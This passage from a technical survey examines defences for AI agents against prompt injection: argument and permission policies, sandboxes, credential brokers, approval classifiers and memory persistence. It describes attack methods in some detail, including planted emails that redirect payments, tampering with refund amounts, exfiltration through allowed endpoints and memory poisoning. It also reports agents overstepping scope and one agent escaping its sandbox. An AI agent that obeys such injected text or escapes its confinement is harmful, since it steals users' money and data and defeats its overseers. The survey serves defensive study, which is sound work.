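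A defence can also work out which values to permit without a written policy for each task. In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) use the fact that tools return some values in typed fields, such as an email's sender or a payment's account, while injected instructions usually arrive in free text. Their software allows a call if the user named its destination, or if a read-only tool returned the destination in a typed field and the same value does not also appear in free text. A few fixed rules and a second model can allow some legitimate calls that this check refuses. The office agent could pay an account from the database's account column but not one that appeared only in the body of an email.

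Lim and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. No standard attack succeeded against SPILLWAY in any of the 12 combinations of model and task group, while Progent and DRIFT, another defence, each let some through in at least seven. But SPILLWAY also removes suspicious text before the model reads it, and one of its rules matches the template that these attacks used. Its check on destinations also doesn't tie the account to the invoice, so if the agent has looked up two suppliers, either one's account could pass.

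*ToolFence* (2026) describes a check that could close this gap by requiring identifiers to match. In its example, an agent cannot use a code forwarded for one order to verify a different order. Likewise, the office could require the account and the invoice number to come from the same database record.

### Policies written from the user's request

Someone who knows the payment system can write a precise rule for paying invoices, but an office assistant handles too many kinds of task for anyone to write rules for each. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that hand-written policies are also prone to error, even with Progent's validation tools.

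*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for each request. Conseca shows the model the request and some context that the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses, but never the content of an email. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, which arguments the agent may pass, and why. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

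The Conseca paper compares the system with two fixed policies on 20 office tasks. It also tests a planted email that tells the agent to forward messages about security problems, even when the user has asked for something else.

| Policy | Tasks completed (average of five runs) | Refused inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
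| Fixed, allowing no changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca allowed as much useful work as the permissive policy and blocked the forwarding whenever it didn't suit the task. A test with one planted email is weak evidence about security, but the comparison shows why a single fixed policy works poorly for a general assistant.

Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that hiding the emails from the model makes it harder to handle data-dependent requests, such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". For the office agent, the model could allow payments only to Harlow Paper, but it could specify the account only if the developer had included the supplier records in the trusted context.

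*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the plan change as the agent works. Before the agent reads anything, a planner writes the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist stops an injected request to book one from London to New York. A list of permitted tools would allow that booking.

When the agent attempts a call outside the plan, DRIFT classifies the tool by whether it only reads data, changes data, or interacts with third parties. It allows calls that only read. For the others, a model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If it doesn't, DRIFT checks with the user. Another component, the isolator, uses a model to find instructions in tool results that conflict with the request, then removes them. Together, these parts reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 1.4% with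 GPT-4o-mini.

DRIFT's exemption for reading is risky because fetching a web page counts as reading, and the URL that the agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. For other unplanned calls, the user's protection depends on a model's judgement, as it does with any policy that a model writes. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models both left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Making the model more cautious would reduce the unneeded grants but lead it to leave out more of the permissions that a task needs.

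### Permissions chosen to fit a plan

In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits the calls it plans to make, and code finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. Services already publish which scopes authorize each call, so nobody has to write a policy.

Several scopes may authorize the same call. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 available operations. MiniScope therefore gives each scope $v$ a cost $c(v)$, the number of operations it permits, and solves

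$$\min \sum_v c(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in S_i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } i$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if the agent receives scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $S_i$ is the set of scopes that authorize call $i$. The user can approve a new scope just once, for the whole session, or permanently. MiniScope stores the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. It checks each call against the approved scopes, then attaches the real credential and forwards the call.

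Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The revised plan needs a broader scope, so the user sees a request for permission to delete messages. The user still has to recognize that something is wrong. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

MiniScope is good at removing permissions that a plan doesn't use. Zhu and colleagues found six real connectors, the links between AI assistants and outside services, that had more permissions than they needed. But MiniScope's cost function counts operations and ignores how much data they reach. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading only public events ranks as broader than the general scope for reading events, because it permits more operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows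 that a task can also have two minimal permissions, neither of which contains the other. Which one is selected then depends on the cost function, so a different function might give a different result.

MiniScope also does not protect against wrong arguments within an approved scope. Paying the attacker's account requires the same scope as paying Harlow Paper, and Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee.

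An agent's plan may call for more access than the task needs. The office agent could look up one invoice, or it could download the whole ledger and search it. If it submits the second plan, MiniScope works out exactly what access the download requires, even though the lookup would need far less. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar choice between processing approved records locally and sending a larger set to an outside analysis service. They argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan.

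Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that achieve goal $g$ with at least quality $q$, let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ needs, and let $G$ be the permissions the agent already has. The planner should first look for

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

and request more access only if it finds no such plan. Some plans have no clear order. One might read a sensitive file locally while another sends a less sensitive file to an outside company, and the user or the organization has to decide which it prefers.

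### Restrictions lost between policy and credential

A correct policy can fail if the component that enforces it receives only part of it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy records both the summary and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that includes only the permission to send mail. The mail server checks this credential correctly but would accept any message to anyone. The office's rule about invoice 4471 would lose its details in the same way if the system turned it into a general token for making transfers.

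Zhou and Zhang state the condition that an implementation has to meet. Let $P$ be the approved policy and $M(P)$ the credentials and checks that implement it. Let $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ be all the effects that those controls allow, let $\alpha$ translate the effects into the policy's terms, and let $[\![P]\!]$ be the effects that the policy permits. The condition is

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

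The general mail credential allows a message to Bob, which the policy doesn't permit, so the implementation fails. An implementation that blocked some permitted messages to Alice would pass, but it would prevent some useful work. The missing restrictions can go into the mail server's checks or into a gateway that every request passes through.

Software can verify the condition only if the policy is simple enough to analyse, the translation $\alpha$ includes every possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the checks. The translation must also be updated when the tools change. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service, a call with the same arguments has a new effect. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts" that list what each tool may access, send and change, but an outdated contract would make the check unreliable.

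A restriction can also be lost when a model turns a policy's purpose into a rule. Tsai and Bagdasarian give a sample Conseca policy for answering urgent work emails. According to the policy's stated reason, recipients must be on a list of work addresses, but the rule accepts any address at the company's domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to catch such mismatches.

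### Enforcement outside the model's view

The software company Redpanda sells the Agentic Data Plane, a system that also decides whether some actions may go ahead. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's design, in which policies, identities and audit records travel between gateways, databases and message channels by routes that the agent can't read or write.

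In one demonstration, agents manage investments for several clients. When an agent requests a client's holdings, its call doesn't include a client number. The gateway identifies the client from the agent's credential and adds the number to the request. Text that tells the agent to look up another client has no effect, because the tool has no field for a client number.

The office could protect payments in the same way. If the payment tool accepted only an invoice number, and the payment system looked up the account and amount itself, the model would have no way to enter the attacker's account.

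The design's approval step is less convincing. The system sends trades above a set value to a person for approval, but the agent that recommends a trade also estimates its value. An agent that reported a $50,000 trade as $500 would avoid approval unless another component recalculated the value. Akidau and colleagues say that the agent cannot avoid approval this way because the system compares the value with the threshold after the agent has finished, but that comparison still uses the agent's estimate.

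The person who approves a trade needs reliable information too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends building the explanation for an approval from facts that the permission system holds, because an injected instruction may control the agent's account of what it is doing. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a hijacked agent that kept asking a reviewer for approval, with no other check in place. Even when the reviewer never tired, the agent eventually carried out a severe action in 92.6% of episodes, because each request had a small chance of being wrongly approved. The reviewer's error rate was an assumption, but the problem would arise with any rate above zero. In the simulation, refusing all requests after a fixed number restored a limit on the harm.

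Google has published a comparable design, an open-source agent that handles customer refunds. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. Google recommends giving each agent its own service account and a key to sign every change it makes to the database. A gateway outside the model also enforces transaction limits.

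The signature identifies the agent responsible and reveals any later tampering, but a manipulated agent can still validly sign a bad refund. The gateway's limit prevents the payment. The gateway inspects the outgoing tool call, so unlike Redpanda's threshold, it doesn't need a separate estimate. A fixed $500 limit would still allow a $400 refund on the $149 order, so the check also needs the order's value.

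Both designs have been demonstrated, but neither has a measured attack success rate. Akidau and colleagues also assume that administrators have written correct policies, since a gateway will enforce a mistaken policy too.

### An attack aimed at the policy writer

Progent uses ordinary code to check tool calls against a policy, but a model that reads tool results proposes that policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. The injections presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorized, to get the model to add it to the policy. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer, and the results were averaged over three runs on part of AgentDojo.

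| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tried one hand-written template on one small model, with eight user tasks in each of three groups. In one group, no attack succeeded even without Progent.

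The defended agent completed about 40% fewer tasks under attack and needed roughly 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable loss with GPT-4o, so much of the loss probably came from a weak policy writer.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that reach their goal through calls the policy already permits. A benchmark from November 2026 consists almost entirely of such attacks.

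### Why a permitted call can be wrong

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, study what they call task tampering, in which planted text corrupts the task the user requested instead of adding a new one. In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says the platform's order record determines the refund. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence falsely states that the refund should be $1,074.99. The agent has to call the refund tool either way, so a successful attack changes only the amount.

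The researchers count planted text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, a buyer may say what was damaged but may not set the refund. The researchers wrote 90 cases of this kind, with several attacks for each, and tested five models.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
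| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, complete | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

For two of the models, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the corrupted calls each policy blocked. With GLM-5, the complete version of DRIFT blocked none of 26 and Progent blocked 5 of 64. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT blocked 3 of 31 and Progent blocked 3 of 52. The rates ranged from 0% to 9.7%. Every block came from a rule about a call's arguments, and none came from checks on which tool the agent used or in what order.

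DRIFT's protection came from the isolator, which removes text before the agent reads it. Adding the plan and checklist reduced the number of completed tasks without stopping more attacks. The isolator worked best against attacks that gave the agent a goal, which succeeded 2.4% of the time. Attacks that used false statements about the current situation succeeded 12.1% of the time, probably because those statements look like ordinary data.

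These figures come from cases that Zhang and colleagues designed so that the harmful call would use a tool the task needs, so they do not mean that policies block fewer than a tenth of all attacks. Many of the correct values also became known only during the run. A policy that a model writes from the request can allow the agent to issue a refund for this order, but it can't yet specify the amount.

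A stricter rule would accept the amount only from the order record. Zhang and colleagues recommend this, and the policies they wrote for CaMeL come close by requiring that amounts and recipients be taken from trusted fields. Attack success fell to 1.3%, but the agent completed only 13.3% of its tasks. The low attack rate is only partly due to the rule, because an agent that completes so few tasks has few chances to do harm. A tool that looks up the amount itself might let the agent complete more tasks, but the benchmark did not include one.

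In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm is in free text, such as the body of an email or a note closing a dispute, which COBRA's rules couldn't check either. Aljumaily and colleagues found the same gap in their strictest check, which still let the agent write a false report to a permitted file or send a harmful link to a permitted recipient.

A call can also be wrong even when every argument in it is correct. *Trust Is Not a Score* points out that a call may satisfy the permission rules after the evidence behind it has gone out of date. For example, a colleague might pay invoice 4471 by hand an hour after the office agent looked it up. The agent still has the right supplier, account and amount, and its permission still covers the payment, so the office pays Harlow Paper twice.

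## Confining command-line tools

Rules about arguments work well when each argument has one clear meaning, such as an account or an amount. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, is hard to limit because its single argument can be a whole program. Developers give agents a shell because this generality lets it replace hundreds of separate tools for searching files, running tests and calling online services.

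### Why a list of allowed commands is weak

Suppose the office lets its agent run only three programs: `ledger` to print accounting records, `pay` to send money through the bank, and `python` to check the arithmetic on invoices. Allowing `python` undoes the restriction, because a Python script can read files, start other programs and open network connections. A hijacked agent can write a script that finds the bank password in `pay`'s settings and then contacts the bank directly.

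The script can do this because a program normally starts with all the permissions of the user who launched it. It can open that user's files and read the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.

Removing interpreters such as Python from the allowlist helps less than it seems, because many ordinary tools also run code they find in a project. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives the examples of `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, and `npm install`, which installs software packages. If an attacker can influence the tests or packages, allowing an agent to run these tools lets the attacker run any code.

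According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of the coding agent's active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without asking for approval. The company found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which it considers essentially the same as allowing every command.

A list of names also takes effect too early, because the agent's software checks the command against the list before starting the program. The software can't see or control what the program does next, including which other programs it starts, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Wang and Zheng (2026) add in *Sandlock* that hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or reimplement it. Their system can react when an agent runs the download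 tool `curl`, but it uses the name only as a cue to tighten other limits.

A list of allowed commands works better than a list of forbidden ones. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues that a coding agent will always find the command nobody thought to forbid. One line of Thakker's ten-line policy lists approved commands, and most of the others restrict files, network access, credentials and changes to shared systems. Thakker wants firewalls and identity systems to enforce several of these restrictions so that they hold even if the agent gets around the command policy.

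### Limits on the process

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny the request. A sandbox uses this control to limit which files, network addresses and other programs a running program can reach. The kernel applies the same limits to every program that the first one starts, whatever its name. If the office agent's `python` can't access the network or open the bank password file, neither can any program that a Python script launches.

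File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why such limits matter even when nobody has tampered with a data source. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste what looked like routine setup instructions into Claude Code. One step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic reports that the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The company's other defences look for actions the user didn't ask for, but this request came from the user. Blocking access to the file or the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft.

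Strict limits also get in the way of legitimate work, so vendors compromise. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default settings of its coding agent:

| Resource | Codex default | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Only in the project folder, with some settings folders protected | The agent can still damage the project |
| Reading files | Most files the user can read | Passwords elsewhere on the computer may be readable |
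| Network | Off | The agent can't download the packages it needs without further permission |

Codex allows broad read access because compilers and build tools depend on files all over the computer. OpenAI also describes a way around the write limit. The agent could alter a code formatter in the project folder, and the user's text editor might then run it outside the sandbox the next time the user saves a file.

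A sandbox may also cover less than its user assumes. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file-editing tools, its connections to outside tools and its hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, run outside the sandbox. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a hook, and the attacker's code ran as soon as the developer opened the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code ignore these settings until the user accepts the project.

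Some agents have no such sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex's developers had put substantial work into operating-system isolation. Hermes had no isolation of its own and depended on the environment it ran in for containment. OpenCode relied only on policy rules.

### A ledger command and a payment broker

The office can confine its two commands separately, because they need different things.

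| | Ledger command | Payment command |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The ledger, read-only | Only the program itself |
| Network | None | None, apart from a local connection to the broker |
| Bank credential | None | None |
| Accepted input | An invoice number | An invoice number |

The ledger command can print the record for invoice 4471, but it can't change the record or send it anywhere. The payment command can't pay anyone itself. It passes the invoice number to a broker, a small program outside the sandbox that holds the bank credential. The broker then does the following:

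```
record = look up the invoice in the accounts database
refuse unless the record is approved and unpaid
reserve the invoice, so that a second request fails
pay record.amount to record.account with the bank credential
mark the invoice as paid and return a receipt
```

A member of staff approves invoices in the accounts system, where the agent has no permission to write. The broker reads the record itself and ignores anything the agent reports about it. If the agent runs a Python script under the same limits as the payment command, the script finds no password and no route to the bank. It can contact the broker but can send only an invoice number. The broker also refuses to pay an invoice that a colleague has already paid by hand, as long as the colleague recorded the payment.

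A hijacked agent can still choose among the approved invoices and might pay Harlow Paper three weeks early. The office can decide whether that matters enough to add a rule about due dates.

The checks are the important part of the broker. In the Help Net Security interview, Thakker warns that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's account. If the office's broker accepted an account and an amount, the money would still be at risk even though the password was hidden.

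Anthropic runs a broker with similar checks for the web version of Claude Code. The agent's sandbox contains only a limited credential that works with the company's proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks that credential and the contents of the request, including whether the code is going to the branch set for that session. According to Anthropic, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request only after these checks.

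Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox that confines each tool call. The tool receives a stand-in for the real credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real one only for requests to an approved service. The tool's authority ends with the call. This design keeps the credential safe and limits where it can be used, but the office would still need its own check on which payments the bank should receive.

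Thakker recommends combining a broker with short-lived credentials. But an agent that holds a short-lived token may also have access to a refresh token, which it could use to obtain new ones indefinitely. In that case, the short lifetime doesn't limit how long the agent has access.

NVIDIA's security testers found another reason to keep credentials out of the sandbox entirely. In some of the agents they attacked, network limits prevented them from sending stolen data out directly, so they led the agent step by step into displaying the secrets in its chat replies. An agent that can read a password can repeat it to the person it is talking to, even when network rules stop it from sending the password elsewhere.

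Separate limits for each command are practical only if sandboxes start quickly, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for this purpose. It lets a developer connect commands so that each passes its output to the next but has its own file and network limits. On their computer, running a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock and 44 times as long with Docker, a common container system. Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten of their checks, which included attempts to read a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address. The checks confirm that the limits work as designed, but none was a determined attempt to break out.

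### Containers, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes isolation methods partly by whether the confined program shares a kernel with the rest of the computer. Programs in an operating-system sandbox share the kernel and run in the user's existing environment. A container also normally shares the kernel but gives the program its own set of files. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code must break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host computer.

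Anthropic uses a different method for each of three products, and its May 2026 account compares them.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Files within reach | Temporary files for one session | Writes in the project folder, reads more widely | Folders that the user shares with it |
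| Main cost | No access to the user's own files | The user must understand shell commands | Starting a whole virtual machine |
| Company security software | Not involved, since the code runs elsewhere | Can observe commands as ordinary processes | Can't see inside |

The container on claude.ai uses gVisor, which places an extra layer between the program and the real kernel. This container exposes the least user data, but an agent that can't open the user's files can't do much of the work people want from Claude Code or Cowork.

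Claude Code relies on its users to judge which commands may run outside the sandbox. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can let a command run unconfined. Anthropic considered that risk acceptable for developers, who can usually read shell commands, but not for the office workers who use Cowork. Cowork's first version therefore ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, where no component could grant an exception.

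In that version, if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't run at all, even to explain what was wrong. So Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and left only the code the agent executes inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the file and network limits still apply to that code. It also moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, and companies now have to decide which of those servers to trust.

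The last row of the table surprised some of Anthropic's customers. Many companies install software that monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software can detect Cowork only as a single process and can't inspect the activity inside it, because the barrier that confines the agent also blocks monitoring. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. A company might reasonably prefer a weaker barrier that lets its security team monitor the agent, particularly if the agent handles nothing very sensitive.

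Strong isolation can also fail. Anthropic found that the standard components in its products held up and that the weak point was the software it had written itself. But Prasakis cites a case in which an autonomous OpenAI agent system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. As agents become more capable, it becomes less safe to assume that nobody will find the remaining flaws.

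Many users of coding agents don't use a sandbox. Of the 68 users Prasakis surveyed, only 26 were using one. Another 35 had never tried, and most of those had never considered it. Current and former sandbox users complained most often about network connections, having to set up their tools again, and sharing files with the sandbox. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's own contacts, a third of whom worked in security, so use among ordinary developers may well be lower.

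### NVIDIA's recommended controls

NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents lists three mandatory controls. The agent may contact only known, approved network addresses. It may not write files outside its project folder. It may not change settings files anywhere, even inside that folder and even with the user's approval, because programs outside the sandbox often run commands from these files.

Codex's defaults come close to these three. NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the project, which Codex doesn't do by default but Cowork's virtual machine does by sharing only selected folders. NVIDIA further recommends using a separate kernel, keeping credentials out of the sandbox, and cleaning the sandbox regularly so that code and secrets don't accumulate. It also recommends that the sandbox cover the whole development environment, including hooks and tool servers, which neither Claude Code's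 sandbox nor the current version of Cowork does.

NVIDIA advises avoiding shell access wherever possible. By that standard, the office shouldn't give its agent a shell just to run `ledger` and `pay`. Two tools that each accept an invoice number would do the same job with much less to confine.

NVIDIA allows exceptions to some limits if the user approves each one separately, and it rejects approvals that carry over to later actions. That advice is sound only if users consider each request.

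### Approval fatigue

Users' approval rate for Claude Code commands has risen from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier to 97% in its August 2026 figures. The high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to one meaningful decision than to a long series of small ones.

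A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, since the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose.

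A sandbox reduces the number of decisions a user has to make, because the agent can run commands within the sandbox's limits without asking. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but the figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Automatic approval and two conflicting tests

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the remaining permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Auto mode always allows tools that only read. It also allows edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review and undo them. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands. Auto mode ignores rules that let an interpreter run any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the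 classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain an injection.

Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions is based on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what an employee had asked for. Auto mode's classifier missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of a separate sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

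Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request had a definite set of permitted targets, as well as similarly named targets that the agent had to leave alone. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

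| Test of auto mode | Unsafe actions | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 89% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 83% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier checked | 91 | 30% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 19% |

Part of the gap comes from file edits, which accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. In Ji and colleagues' test environment, lists of jobs and stored files were kept as files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing something, it often edited the list instead, and auto mode allows such edits without checking them. These edits would matter in a project that controls live systems through its files, but in an ordinary software project a developer could usually undo them.

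That leaves a miss rate of 70% for the actions the classifier did check, probably mostly because of the choice of tasks. Deleting a whole database looks dangerous, but cancelling one job looks routine, and whether it is permitted depends on who owns the job. The owner appeared in the results of the agent's earlier search, but the classifier doesn't receive results, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges. Consistent with this explanation, Ji and colleagues found that the classifier caught commands with many targets more often than commands aimed precisely at one wrong target, although differences between the tasks account for some of that pattern.

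The two figures are therefore compatible, as Ji and colleagues stress. They deliberately wrote difficult cases, so the 81% doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in daily use. They also tested one model in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it protects. But the 83% shouldn't reassure anyone whose agent has to choose between similar targets. Auto mode also blocked 20% of the safe actions in Ji and colleagues' test and raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

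Paying invoices is a task of this kind. A command to pay invoice 4471 looks like a command to pay invoice 4417, so a reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which invoice the office has approved. The broker can tell because it looks up which one was approved.

Auto mode did better in an independent test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. However, Anthropic reports that attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks switched off. The models themselves provided nearly all of the resistance, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

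### What an allowed network address permits

Most agents need some network access, so developers usually list the addresses an agent may contact. Allowing an address also allows everything the service there can do for anyone with an account.

Cowork had a gap of this kind. Its network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

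A rule about which functions the agent may use would not have helped, because Cowork needs to upload files. The suspicious part of the request was whose account it used. Anthropic therefore added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes on a request only if it carries the token issued for that session. The proxy has to be on the user's computer because, according to Anthropic, the company's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program.

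Package downloads create a similar problem. Public package sites are often on the list of allowed sites because coding agents need them, but strangers can publish there. Thakker recommends pointing agents to an internal copy that holds only reviewed packages. Sandlock can restrict the type of request and the part of a site it goes to. For encrypted connections, which most sites now use, it can do this only if the confined program first accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic.

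Thakker doubts that network controls can stop an agent from leaking private data in the URL of a page it requests. Thakker told Help Net Security that an agent that has read untrusted content shouldn't be able to send data out unless someone approves it. FIDES enforces a similar rule with labels.

The office avoids most of these problems by keeping the bank off the agent's list. If the payment command could contact the bank directly, a hijacked agent might add a new payee, download statements or log in to the attacker's account. Only the broker can contact the bank, and it sends only one kind of request.

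### Two confined tools and one model

These limits apply to individual programs, but the model can pass data between them. Suppose the mailbox command can't open the ledger, and the ledger command has no network access. Harlow Paper emails to ask the agent to confirm which bank account the office has on file for a rival supplier. The model reads the email, runs the ledger command, and writes the rival's account number in its reply, so confidential data leaves the office even though each program stayed within its limits.

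Wang and Zheng state the same limitation for Sandlock, which controls what each command can do but not the content it passes to the next. NVIDIA's guidance leaves users to deal with manipulated output. Thakker suggests that companies rehearse an attack in which a support agent reads one malicious message and then, over the following week, discloses other customers' records a few at a time in its normal replies. A sandbox would record nothing unusual, because the agent would be reading the same data and sending the same kinds of messages as usual.

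Preventing this requires separate contexts for the two sources, or labels that follow the ledger's data into the reply. Stopping the agent may not be enough, because it may already have saved the attacker's instruction in a file it will read at the start of its next session.

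## Separating memory and task state from permissions

The controls so far mostly work within a single session, but agents also keep state between sessions, such as notes about their users, project files, scheduled jobs and approvals. When software loads that state into a new session, it can bring back text that controls in an earlier session kept away from the payment tool, with no record of who wrote it.

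### A supplier email that returns a week later

Suppose the office agent has a memory file and a payment tool that accepts an account number. On Monday an employee asks for a summary of the week's supplier mail. One email, apparently from Harlow Paper, says the company has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent makes no payment, so no payment check applies. Before the session ends, it saves a note listing that number as Harlow Paper's new account.

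A week later, the employee asks the agent to pay Harlow Paper's latest invoice. The software starts a fresh session and loads the memory file, and the agent pays the account in the note without having opened any email in this session. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, so it would not block the payment unless someone had labelled the memory file as untrusted.

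In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied the software around 12 agents, including Codex and Claude Code. Agents commonly load memory files into every new session, and a file in the user's home folder can affect every project. Developers train models to give tool results less weight than user instructions, but text that an agent copies from a web page into a memory file may return in a more trusted role. The researchers built working attacks against all 12 agents. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about their users.

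*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such text stays effective. It joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences, ran each task in its own session, and gave the agent one of five open-source memory systems. The attacker acted only once, by adding text to one tool result. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences that each stayed within one area of work, such as banking. A sequence counts as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session.

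| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved the basic text | Sequences affected by the basic text | Sequences affected by text tuned to the memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
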